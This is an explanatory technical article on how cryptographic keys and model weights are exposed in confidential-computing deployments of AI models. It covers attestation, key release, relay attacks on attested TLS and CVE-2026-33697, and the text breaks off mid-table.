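# Plaintext key exposure windows in confidential computing for deployed AI models

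## Background: keys, protected memory and attestation

Confidential computing lets people run software on a computer whose operator they do not fully trust. The processor isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and produces signed evidence of what it started. An AI developer can use this to run a model on somebody else's hardware without handing over the model. The isolated program still needs cryptographic keys, and while it uses a key, a readable copy normally exists somewhere in the machine. Anyone who copies the key during that time may be able to keep using it long afterwards on a different computer.

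### A rented server and its keys

A company that has trained a language model may want to run it on a rented server with GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. The company encrypts the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and sends them to the server, which has to decrypt them before it can answer any questions. When users connect, the server decrypts their prompts, runs the model and encrypts the answers. It may also sign each answer so that users can check which model it came from.

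NVIDIA's *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026, describes a design for much the same situation. The model arrives fully encrypted, a key-release service checks the state of the hardware and software, and the protected program can read the weights only after the check succeeds. NVIDIA also lists running proprietary models on third-party infrastructure as a main use of its container software.

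Five kinds of key matter in the rented server:

- The *weights key* decrypts the stored model. It is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts.
- The *request key* is the private key with which the server decrypts users' prompts or sets up their encrypted connections.
- *Session keys* are temporary keys that protect traffic between the main processor's protected memory and the GPU.
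- The *response-signing key* signs statements about which model produced which output.
- The *attestation key* belongs to the hardware and signs reports about what the machine is running.

A thief with a decryption key can read things. A thief with a signing key can forge them: false answers that appear to come from the genuine model, or false reports that appear to come from genuine hardware. (A transformer's key-value cache also holds "keys", but those are intermediate results of the model's attention calculation and have nothing to do with cryptography.)

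A key has to be readable when it is used because it is an input to the calculation. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of hardware makers, cloud providers and software developers, gives a simplified example from elliptic-curve cryptography in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The processor uses a secret whole number $n$ to compute $Q = nP$, where $P$ is a known point on a curve. Computing $Q$ is easy, but recovering $n$ from $P$ and $Q$ is infeasible. The processor reads the binary digits of $n$ from left to right. It starts with $P$ for the first digit, then doubles the running total at each later digit and also adds $P$ if that digit is 1. For $n = 13$, which is 1101 in binary, it starts with $P$, doubles and adds to reach $3P$, doubles to $6P$, then doubles and adds to reach $13P$. It has to read each digit of the secret to know whether to add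 $P$. A specialised security chip can do this calculation instead, but its circuits still have to read the key.

The weights also have to be decrypted, for a similar reason. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would in principle remove this need. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged these methods too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference and treated full decryption as a requirement.

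### Protected memory

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from everything else on the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as an environment that prevents unauthorised parties from viewing or altering data in use, or altering the running code. These parties can include the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the building.

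Most TEEs are now *confidential virtual machines* (CVMs), according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026). A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, controlled by another program called the hypervisor. In a CVM, the hardware protects the whole virtual machine (the *guest*) from the real machine's operating system, hypervisor and administrators (the *host*). Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

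Memory encryption provides part of this protection. Gu, Valdez and colleagues describe the mechanism in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), as background to their security study of NVIDIA's GPUs. Each CVM has its own temporary encryption key. An encryption engine in the memory controller, on the same silicon as the processor, encrypts data when the guest writes it to the memory chips and decrypts it when the guest reads it back. Software inside the guest works with ordinary readable data, while the wires and memory chips carry only ciphertext. Access checks in the processor provide the rest of the protection by restricting what the host can do with the guest's memory.

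GPUs need a different arrangement because, as Gu and colleagues point out, code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory while the GPU works on them. The GPU therefore protects that memory by blocking access to it. The connection between processor and GPU is treated as untrusted, so the guest encrypts data with a session key and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. NVIDIA introduced these features with its Hopper generation of chips, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes the Rubin generation as the third to have them.

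Outsiders can check only part of this design. Gu and colleagues probed the control registers of an H100, a Hopper GPU, from the position of a hostile host. With protection switched on, 99.78% of the positions they read returned zero, which is consistent with a working barrier. Another 1,042 positions returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do. Customers therefore have to take part of the design on trust, although the returned values are not evidence of a leak.

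### Attestation

Isolation is of little use to the model's owner if the server is merely pretending to provide it. *Attestation* deals with this. It is a signed hardware report of what code and firmware a TEE started with, which a remote party can check. The Confidential Computing Consortium sets out a typical exchange:

1. The verifier (the party that wants assurance) opens a secure channel to the server and sends a *challenge*, a fresh random value.
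2. The server passes the challenge to a trusted hardware component and asks for evidence of its state.
3. That component gathers measurements of the software, normally cryptographic hashes, and signs them together with the challenge.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with values it already considers good, and confirms that its own challenge is in the report.

The last check stops a server from replaying an old report made when it was in good order. If all the checks succeed, a *key broker* (the service that holds the weights key or controls access to it) can release the key to the server.

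Trust in a GPU's attestation depends on its attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the factory burns a unique identity key into each NVIDIA GPU, and the evidence suggests that only one engine on the chip can access it. The GPU derives the attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and the identity key certifies it. The verifier follows the certificate chain to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

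Attestation measurements mainly describe the system at launch, and the Confidential Computing Consortium warned in 2026 that attestation will not detect a successful exploit that comes later. However, the server receives the weights key after the attestation check and uses the request key for as long as it serves users. A clean report is therefore evidence about the software that was about to receive a key, but it does not show who has read the key since.

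The amount of software the report covers also varies. The consortium explains that measurements commonly cover the virtual machine's image but not the applications that start inside it later. If the machine also allows remote logins, an administrator can change the running system without changing any measurement. Stricter designs measure the application too and remove login services and interactive shells, so that the program requesting a secret is exactly the one the owner approved.

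### Four meanings of "plaintext"

Engineers say that a key is "in plaintext" when a machine holds it in usable form. That can describe four quite different situations.

| Where the key is readable | Who or what can read it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary memory | Any sufficiently privileged software on the machine, and anyone who can read the memory chips | The weights key on a rented server with no TEE |
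| In a CVM's memory | Sufficiently privileged software inside the guest; the memory bus carries ciphertext | The request key in a protected inference server |
| Only in processor registers or caches | Code running on that part of the chip while the key is there | An encryption key that software takes care never to write to main memory |
| Inside a device that never exports it | The device's own circuits; software can only ask for operations | The identity key burned into a GPU |

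Descriptions of real systems often leave unclear what they mean by "protected memory". The Confidential Computing Consortium, for instance, describes a deployment in which keys go to protected memory and never to disk. This protects the keys from anyone who steals the disk and from a host administrator who dumps the server's memory. It doesn't protect them from a malicious program that has gained full privileges inside the guest, because the memory controller decrypts everything for that program.

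A key stored in a CVM's memory also passes through the processor's registers and caches each time the processor uses it. Keeping a key only in registers is a stronger condition. It means that no copy goes out to main memory, even in encrypted form, so somebody watching the memory bus would have no ciphertext of the key to analyze.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers, can sign or encrypt with its keys without ever exporting them. A good key-management service works similarly over a network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that an attacker then needs authorisation to use the key rather than knowledge of the key itself. An intruder who takes over an authorised server can submit requests until somebody withdraws the authorisation, but does not get a copy of the key. A TPM cannot run a language model because it performs only a fixed set of operations.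 The decrypted weights must therefore be held outside it, and in many designs so must the weights key.

### How long a key is there, and how long it is useful

Three terms keep apart questions about time that are easy to confuse.

*Residence time* is how long a key stays in memory in usable form. If the rented server receives the weights key at 09:00, finishes decrypting the model at 09:10 and immediately overwrites every copy of the key, the residence time is ten minutes. The server needs the request key for as long as it accepts prompts, so if it keeps one request key and accepts prompts for thirty days, that key's residence time is thirty days.

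An *exposure window* is a period in which a secret key exists in usable form in a place that an attacker could read. The window depends on who the attacker is. For an intruder inside the guest, the weights key's exposure window runs from 09:00 to 09:10, but for a host administrator who has only software tools, there is no window, provided that the hardware works as its makers intend.

A short window can also occur often. The host decides when the machine starts and stops, so a hostile operator could restart the server and get another ten-minute window when it reloads the model, unless the key broker limits how often it releases the key.

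A key's *validity period* is how long others continue to accept or rely on it, and so how long a stolen copy is useful. The weights key decrypts every copy of the model that the company encrypted with it, on any computer, for as long as those copies exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about attackers who steal the encrypted weights first and keep them until they can decrypt them. A key that was in memory for ten minutes could still be useful to such an attacker years later. A forger can use a stolen copy of the response-signing key until users stop accepting signatures made with it, even if the server has erased its own copy.

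*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the keys that encrypt a CVM's memory sit in hardware slots the hypervisor cannot access, and that the hardware destroys them when the virtual machine closes. After that, a stolen copy could decrypt only ciphertext the thief had already recorded. The residence time and validity period of these keys therefore end at about the same time, whereas for the weights key the two can differ by a factor of many thousands.

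### The usual threat model

A threat model specifies which attackers a system should withstand and which it ignores. Most confidential-computing products use a threat model with the same few standard parts. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a chapter of the reference design above, is a clear published example.

NVIDIA does not trust the platform operator with unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of running memory, even though the operator installs the firmware and starts the virtual machine. The design should stop a host administrator from reading guest memory, and stop an attacker from copying unencrypted weights off a disk or attaching standard debugging tools. A host can be untrusted without being malicious. In the Linux kernel documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the host as potentially misbehaving and excludes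 it from trust because it has a large amount of attackable software. They also note that the host still controls the data that passes between the guest and its devices, among other things, and possibly the clock and some of the randomness that the guest uses.

The guest's own code is trusted. NVIDIA says its protection does not cover a malicious guest image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code inside the CVM, an application that logs users' data, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. These exclusions leave a large gap in key protection, because the inference server handles the request key while processing untrusted input. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes in a technical position paper that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

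Confidential computing vendors do not promise availability. The operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the machine, as NVIDIA states directly. Denial of service inconveniences the model's owner but does not by itself reveal a key.

NVIDIA's protection does not cover side channels either, which are indirect clues to secret data, such as timing or power consumption. In the calculation of $nP$ above, each digit 1 requires an extra addition, so an observer who can distinguish the operations by their power use can read off $n$ without seeing memory. The programmer can hide the difference by adding a dummy operation for each 0, and the Confidential Computing Consortium accordingly treats side channels as a joint responsibility of hardware vendors, software vendors and application developers. Reshetova and Bilbao count side channels among the threats a guest kernel must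 guard against. The exclusion in NVIDIA's model therefore concerns who has to deal with side channels and does not imply that the problem is small.

The published threat models differ most on physical attacks. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium placed basic ones in scope, such as monitoring the memory bus and extracting data from chilled memory chips, and excluded those that need long or invasive access to the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur set a similar scope for NVIDIA in 2025, with protection against devices inserted on the memory and GPU connections as a stated goal. NVIDIA's newer trust model lists physical attack as something it does not protect against. The two NVIDIA texts need not contradict each other, since one describes a family of chips and the other a complete deployment, but a customer would get a different idea of what the server can withstand depending on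 which one they read. The consortium now says that the technology does not cover all physical attacks and depends partly on the physical security of the data centre, which the operator provides in the case of the rented server.

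## How an attested server receives its decryption key

The weights key has to reach the rented server over a network that the server's operator can watch and redirect. The key broker therefore checks the server's attestation report and encrypts the weights key to a public key inside the signed report, so that only software holding the matching private key can decrypt it. If the broker approved the report but sent the weights key over an ordinary connection, whoever controlled the other end would receive it.

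### The exchange in symbols

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a compact version of this exchange. They wanted an auditor to be able to run safety benchmarks on a model without seeing its weights, and their protocol starts with the developer loading an encrypted model into a TEE. It relies on three standard cryptographic tools. The TEE uses a hash function to measure the model, and the other two protect the key and the data:

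- A *key encapsulation mechanism* lets a sender share a new symmetric key with the owner of a public key. $\text{KeyGen}()$ makes a public key $pk$ and a private key $sk$. $\text{Encapsulate}(pk)$ gives the sender a random symmetric key $k$ and an encrypted form of it, $c$. $\text{Decapsulate}(sk, c)$ gives the owner of $sk$ the same $k$.
- *Authenticated encryption* encrypts data $x$ as $\text{Encrypt}(k, x)$, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the ciphertext.

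The hardware provides $\text{Attest}(d)$, which returns a report $(d, m, \sigma)$. Here $d$ is any data the software supplies, $m$ is the measurement of the loaded code, and $\sigma$ is the hardware's signature over $d$ and $m$.

Let $W$ be the weights key, $M$ the model's weights, and $C_M = \text{Encrypt}(W, M)$ the encrypted model already on the rented server's disk. The exchange below follows the published protocol, with a separate key broker and an added challenge.

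1. The broker picks a random challenge $n$ and sends it to the server. The challenge is not secret.
2. The server runs $(pk, sk) \leftarrow \text{KeyGen}()$. The private key $sk$ is the first new secret. It sits in the CVM's memory, where any sufficiently privileged software in the guest can read it.
3. The server asks the hardware for $A = (\{pk, n\}, m, \sigma)$ and sends $A$ to the broker. The hardware uses its attestation key to compute $\sigma$ but never shows that key to the guest.
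4. The broker checks $\sigma$ and the certificates behind it, confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked them, compares $m$ with its list of approved software, and looks for its own $n$. No new secret appears.
5. The broker runs $(k, c) \leftarrow \text{Encapsulate}(pk)$, computes $e \leftarrow \text{Encrypt}(k, W)$ and sends $c$ and $e$. The transport key $k$ is now readable in the broker's memory. An eavesdropper sees only $c$ and $e$.
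6. The server computes $k \leftarrow \text{Decapsulate}(sk, c)$ and then $W \leftarrow \text{Decrypt}(k, e)$. Both keys become readable inside the CVM, while the host still sees ciphertext.
7. The server computes $M \leftarrow \text{Decrypt}(W, C_M)$. The weights become readable inside the CVM, and later in the GPU's memory.

The original protocol, in *Attestable Audits*, is simpler. The developer checks the report without a broker and encrypts the model directly with $k$, so there is no long-lived $W$ to steal, but the developer has to encrypt and send the whole model again for every launch. A thief who copies $k$ also needs a recording of that launch's transfer, whereas a thief who copies $W$ can use any copy of the encrypted model. The protocol also leaves out the challenge, and Schnabl and colleagues state that real systems need the replay prevention and key rotation that their listings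 omit.

The private key $sk$ needs as much protection as the weights key, because anyone who recorded $c$ and $e$ on the network and obtained $sk$ even a month later could carry out steps 6 and 7 on their own computer. The server doesn't need $sk$ after step 6 and can overwrite it. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave (Amazon's name for the type of TEE used) shuts down once it has prepared the model, which ends the residence time of both $sk$ and $k$. Until then, $k$ has to stay in memory because the enclave compresses the model to lower numerical precision and uses $k$ again to encrypt the result for the developer.

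One line of the printed algorithm has the enclave encrypt that result with $c$ instead of $k$. This is evidently a misprint, since the paper's prose uses $k$. A programmer who copied the line literally would protect the model with a value that had already been sent over the network unencrypted.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Copying a model into the enclave took two minutes or less. The prototype ran on CPUs and generated 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the same model on an unprotected GPU. It shows that the exchange works in practice, but it did not involve GPU keys or attestation.

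### Attesting the processor and the GPU together

A large model needs a GPU, so the key broker must check both the CPU and the GPU before it releases a secret. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls this "composite attestation". When the workload needs a secret, the attestation agent, a program inside the CVM, opens a handshake with the broker and gathers the evidence.

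The processor's report shows that approved software started in a genuine CVM, and the GPU's report covers the GPU's identity and firmware. The broker therefore follows two certificate chains, one to Intel or AMD and one to NVIDIA. If both reports contain the broker's challenge, both are recent.

A shared challenge doesn't prove that the two chips are in the same machine, because a dishonest host could fetch a genuine report from a GPU in another machine. Software in the guest must therefore set up its session key with the GPU it will actually use, and refuse to continue unless that GPU proves that it holds the key named in the report. The processor's report covers the software that makes this check, so the broker's confidence in the GPU depends partly on that software being correct. A fault in it could send the weights to the wrong device even though both signatures were valid.

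Requiring two reports is different from accepting either of two kinds of hardware. Schnabl and colleagues discuss running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that readers of the result can choose which one to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but weakens confidentiality, because any one broken TEE can leak the model. A broker that releases the weights key to any of several approved platforms creates the same confidentiality risk.

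### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release. It is meant for model builders whose customers want to run the model on infrastructure they control. As Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it, the builder approves a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets them. The builder can withdraw access later if the conditions change, but this cannot retrieve a key that somebody has already copied.

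The protected workload requests a single-use challenge from the key broker. Attestation by the processor, and by the GPU if the builder requires it, binds the challenge to a measurement of the running workload and a transport key. The broker checks the certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the decryption key for that workload. If it finds any mismatch, it releases no key.

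OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help outsiders confirm that a distributed program matches its source code, but they do not test whether the broker gives keys to the right machines.

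The public release contains much less than OPAQUE's own trial. Its quick-start demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The conformance suite has 91 cases in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), and Help Net Security reports that all of them test the protocol's logic against synthetic certificate roots. The suite skips cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Passing all 91 cases gives a developer good reason to think the code makes the right decision when given correctly labelled evidence. The suite would not catch a mistake in checking a real NVIDIA signature, so the developer has to test for that on the machine that will run the model.

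OPAQUE acknowledges that even perfect verification cannot establish where a signature was made. Verification takes a public key, a message and a signature, and checks only whether the signature was computed with the matching private key. A signature made on a laptop with a stolen key therefore passes the same test as one made inside the chip.

Suppose an attacker has extracted the attestation key from one genuine processor, which researchers have done by physical means. The attacker generates $pk$ and $sk$ on a laptop, then signs a report containing $pk$, the broker's new challenge and the measurement of the approved software. The challenge, measurement and certificate chain all pass the broker's checks, so the broker encrypts the weights key to the attacker's $pk$. Fresh challenges don't prevent this because the attacker can sign a new report for each one. Revocation would stop the attack,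 but only after someone had discovered the theft and reported it to the manufacturer.

### What a check at start-up leaves open

Attestation focuses on what was loaded at launch even when a TEE protects a single process rather than a virtual machine. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains that such TEEs, including Intel's SGX, attest the protected code and its initial state. The paper's protocol also measures the program that calls the TEE, both at start-up and at run time. It still assumes that nobody can modify the Linux kernel after boot, since the kernel takes part in the measuring. The paper also cites earlier research on Keylime, a tool for continuous integrity checking, which found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade detection and showed that unexpected system updates could cause false alarms. Measuring more often shortens the time between check and use,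 but the broker must still rely on whichever component does the measuring.

The gap matters for keys because an attacker can use an old report and a leaked key together even when neither is useful alone. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, lists replaying old reports among the attacks that can expose confidential data.

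If the broker for the rented server issues no challenges, an attacker who has copied $sk$ can reuse an old report to obtain the weights key, even after the server has erased it. For example, the server starts properly on Monday, sends a report containing $pk$ and receives the weights key. It erases the weights key ten minutes later but leaves $sk$ in memory. On Wednesday an attacker exploits a bug in the inference program and copies $sk$. By Friday the company has taken the server offline, but the attacker sends Monday's report to the broker from elsewhere. The signature is still valid and the measurement is still on the approved list, so the broker encrypts the weights key to $pk$, and the attacker decrypts it with $sk$.

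A fresh challenge prevents an attacker from replaying an old report, because a report made on Monday cannot contain a random value generated on Friday. It does not help if the attacker is still inside the guest with enough privileges to request new reports. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that on AMD's SEV-SNP, the guest supplies the report's data field and the firmware signs it without interpreting it. An intruder could therefore create a new key pair and obtain a genuine, up-to-date report containing the public key, and the report's measurement would still describe the clean launch. A broker that refuses to release the decryption key twice to the same launch would block this attack.

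The signature also doesn't verify how the guest made its keys. Sardar and colleagues say that cloned virtual machines, rolled-back random number generators and defective software can make a private key predictable or repeated. One fault, CVE-2025-62626, could cause some AMD Zen 5 processors to return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. Sardar and colleagues do not claim that this fault broke any particular attested system. But an attacker who can guess $sk$ doesn't need to read any memory, so shortening the key's time in memory wouldn't protect against this attack.

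### Diverting and relaying an attested connection

NVIDIA's container design does not protect network connections between applications, so applications have to set up their own secure channels. Many developers use TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and add attestation to it. In *attested TLS*, the client checks the server's attestation evidence while setting up the connection, then sends its secrets over that connection. The client might be a broker delivering a weights key or a user submitting a prompt.

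Ordinary TLS gives the client a certified name for the server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and a protocol proposed to the IETF, both of which send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker on the network can redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE.

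This *diversion attack* does not harm confidentiality if the other machine's TEE is sound. The IETF draft therefore lists two preconditions, control of the network and access to the attestation key of any one machine. The attacker can choose whichever machine is easiest to compromise and need not touch the server the client wanted to reach.

In a *relay attack*, the attacker connects to the genuine server, obtains fresh evidence and presents it to the client on a different connection. The client accepts the attacker as the protected software, but the attacker holds the keys to the connection and can read everything sent over it. A challenge alone does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the genuine server.

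*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) calls both attacks endpoint-substitution relays because they have the same outcome. The client gives a secret to a receiver that the attacker can read, while the genuine service carries on with the expected work and nothing seems wrong. According to the paper, it is enough for the attacker to use a live protected environment that the client's policy accepts, or to copy the means of receiving secrets, such as a private key, out of such an environment.

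### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

A server can try to prevent relays by putting a value from the TLS connection into the data field that the hardware signs. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven candidate values using ProVerif, a program that analyses a mathematical model of a protocol against an adversary who can intercept, alter and send messages. All seven candidates belong to *intra-handshake attestation*, in which the server sends its evidence during the handshake that opens the connection.

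In the table, $n_c$ is a random value that TLS clients always send and $n_a$ is a separate challenge for attestation. The early exporter, $exp_0$, is a value that both ends derive from the client's opening message. The server's temporary TLS key pair consists of the public key $pk_E$ and the private key $sk_E$. The symbol $\|$ means concatenation.

| | Value in the signed report | Where the researchers found it in use |
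|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n_c$ | Meta's AI, as of July 2026 |
| 2 | $n_a$ | None listed |
| 3 | $exp_0$ | None listed |
| 4 | $pk_E$ | None listed |
| 5 | $n_a \| exp_0$ | None listed |
| 6 | $n_a \| pk_E$ | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | $n_a \| pk_E \| exp_0$ | Version 06 of the IETF proposal |

Their test for a safe binding compares secrets at the two ends. If a client accepts evidence $ev$ on a connection with secret $x$, and a server issued $ev$ on a connection with secret $y$, then the two must be the same connection:

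$$\text{ClientAccepts}(ev, x) \wedge \text{ServerIssues}(ev, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

In a relay attack, $x$ and $y$ differ because the client shares one secret with the attacker and the server shares another. TLS derives several secrets in turn, and the researchers define three levels of binding. Level 1 concerns the initial shared secret, level 2 the key that protects the client's handshake messages, and level 3 the key that protects the client's application data. Level 3 matters most here because a client sending a weights key would encrypt it with the application key.

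None of the seven bindings passed, but some of the attacks are much harder than others. When the report contains only $n_c$, the attacker forwards that number to a genuine server and returns the evidence, without stealing any key. When the report contains $pk_E$, the attacker also needs $sk_E$ to sign the client's handshake. The researchers suggest that $sk_E$ might leak through a software vulnerability, or that someone else might have it because another party supplied it to the server at run time.

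They conclude that evidence sent during the handshake can reach level 2 at best. This is because TLS computes the application key from the shared secret and a record of the handshake through the server's final message. That record includes the evidence, so evidence tied to the key would have to contain a value calculated from itself.

### The published vulnerability

CVE-2026-33697 is the public identifier for this weakness in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key through physical access, a side channel or a transient execution attack, which exploits work a processor does in advance and then discards. With that key, the attacker can relay or divert the connection, and the client cannot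 detect this from the attestation report.

Ordinary TLS has a similar dependence, since a thief with a web server's private key can usually impersonate the server. The researchers object that attestation should improve on this but doesn't in these designs. If the attestation report also depended on the connection's shared secret, evidence from the attacker's connection to the genuine server would not match the client's connection, even after $sk_E$ had leaked.

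The key-release exchange described earlier is somewhat more resistant. The broker encrypts the weights key to the public key in the server's report and does not rely on the connection for secrecy, so an attacker who only forwards the report gets back $c$ and $e$ and still needs $sk$ to decrypt them. Adding attested TLS around this exchange is therefore safer than replacing the exchange with it. In either design, a temporary key can be worth stealing even if it lasts only minutes.

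The severity figures need some caution. CVE-2026-33697 scores 7.5 out of 10, and Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for several hardware attacks on TEEs to argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But an attacker must obtain a key before exploiting the CVE, possibly through a hardware attack. The draft by Sardar and colleagues also lists 14 published entries, some of which overlap. CVE-2026-33697 appears three times, under its American and European identifiers and as the vendor's own advisory. Five of the entries from another vendor, Privasys, describe the same failure to bind evidence to the connection in different components.

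Some of the later entries are more alarming than the original. In August 2026 Cocos AI disclosed a flaw, rated 9.1 for severity, in which its software could accept AMD evidence with an empty or missing data field. Such evidence is not tied to any key or connection, so the designers' choice among the seven bindings made no difference if the verifier did not require a binding.

### Fixes and disagreements

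No patch existed when the CVE appeared on 26 March 2026. The database entry recommends up-to-date firmware, strict checking of every field in the report and, where possible, certificates for both ends. According to the entry, these measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

The main proposed remedy is to attest after the handshake. Both ends can then use a TLS exporter to derive a value from the finished connection's secrets, and the server can include that value in its report. A relayed report fails because the attacker's two connections produce different values. Privasys withdrew its handshake-based version in September 2026 and adopted this approach. The proposers of the IETF protocol withdrew their draft in July, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's project closed its code repository the same month. As of September, Sardar and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's AI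 still vulnerable. They published this assessment in an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, although a conference has accepted the underlying relay paper after peer review.

Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys have all published security advisories about the weakness in their own products, and Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* also lists its own product among those affected. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts that the attack is real but argues that it affects one way of joining attestation to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He recommends completing attestation first and then supplying secrets. He is an executive at Anjuna, which says its product already works this way, so he has a commercial interest in the distinction. The distinction is still fair, because the relay attacks don't require the hardware to sign a false measurement.

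Sources disagree more sharply about whether a report that identifies the server's certificate is enough to prevent relays. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats designs that bind session-specific data, such as the certificate, as robust against relays, and regards only those that bind a bare nonce as weak. Sardar and colleagues reject bindings that rest on the server's public key. The disagreement depends on whether the server's private key stays secret. An attacker without that key cannot use it to complete the handshake, but if software or physical access can expose the key, the certificate's presence in the report no longer shows who is on the connection.

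Attesting after the handshake does not stop an attacker from diverting the connection to a machine whose attestation key they have stolen, because they can use that key to sign a report for the diverted connection. The client needs to know whose machine has answered. TEE Anchor proves that the machine belongs to a particular organisation, and assumes that physical attacks are infeasible on that organisation's premises. For the rented server, that organisation is the operator, which the model's owner had hoped not to have to trust.

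## Which keys stay in memory during serving, and for how long

The rented server needs its weights key only while it loads the model, but it needs several other keys for as long as it answers prompts. The weights also stay unencrypted inside the GPU for that whole period. Erasing the weights key quickly is worthwhile, but an attacker could still steal the other keys or the weights.

### One server from start-up to shutdown

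Suppose the server runs for thirty days. The clock times here are illustrative.

1. **08:55.** The CVM starts and loads NVIDIA's driver. The driver and the GPU agree on their session keys.
2. **08:58.** The server creates its request key, its response-signing key and a temporary key pair for receiving the weights key. It then collects attestation reports from the processor and the GPU.
3. **09:00.** The key broker sends the weights key. The server starts decrypting the model and passing it to the GPU.
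4. **09:10.** The whole model is in GPU memory. The server overwrites every copy of the weights key and the temporary private key.
5. **Days 1 to 30.** The server answers prompts, using its request, session and response-signing keys.
6. **Day 30.** The GPU resets, deletes its session keys and wipes its memory. The processor destroys the key that encrypted the CVM's memory, so anything left in the memory chips is unreadable.

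| Key | Where it is readable | Residence time | Who could read it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights key | CVM memory | 10 minutes per start (illustrative) | Sufficiently privileged software in the guest | Every copy of the model encrypted with it |
| Request key | CVM memory | 30 days (illustrative) | The same, plus an intruder in the program that handles connections | Users' prompts, or the ability to pose as the server |
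| Session keys | CVM memory and engines inside the GPU | Until shutdown or key replacement, here 30 days (illustrative) | The guest's kernel, and the inference program for some of them | Traffic between the CVM and the GPU |
| Response-signing key | CVM memory | 30 days (illustrative) | Sufficiently privileged software in the guest, or an intruder in the program that signs | Forged statements about the model's answers |
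| GPU attestation key | Inside the GPU | Outlasts the CVM, because the GPU can derive it again | No guest or host software, if the GPU works as designed | Forged GPU reports |
| Processor attestation key | The manufacturer's attestation component, outside the CVM | Outlasts the CVM | No guest or ordinary host software, if the processor works as designed | Forged processor reports, which could persuade a broker to release the weights key |

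Ten minutes may be a long time to load a model from fast storage. Asad and Grunseid (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026) measured encrypted transfers between a CVM and a single B200 GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a 100-gigabyte model would reach the GPU in ten seconds. A server that decrypted the model as it loaded might need the weights key for about that long, if its disk and network could keep up. This estimate is based on transfer speed, and the study, by the company Confidential.ai, did not measure attestation or CVM start-up time.

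### How the CVM and the GPU agree on session keys

Most of the public detail about NVIDIA's session keys comes from Gu and colleagues, who worked on a server with AMD processors and H100 GPUs. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and intercepted calls made by the closed parts.

The driver and the GPU use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure channels. On the GPU, the other party is the *GPU System Processor* (GSP), a small processor that handles initialisation and manages the chip's resources. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the two carry out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In its elliptic-curve form, this uses the same multiplication of a known point $P$ as the earlier example of $nP$:

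1. The driver picks a secret number $a$ and sends $aP$ to the GPU.
2. The GPU picks a secret number $b$ and sends $bP$ to the driver.
3. The driver computes $a(bP)$ and the GPU computes $b(aP)$. Both get $abP$.

The host carries these messages and sees $P$, $aP$ and $bP$, but it cannot feasibly compute $abP$ from them. The two ends use their shared result to establish a *master secret*, and from that they derive all the keys for the link. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100:

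| Part of the GPU | Keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
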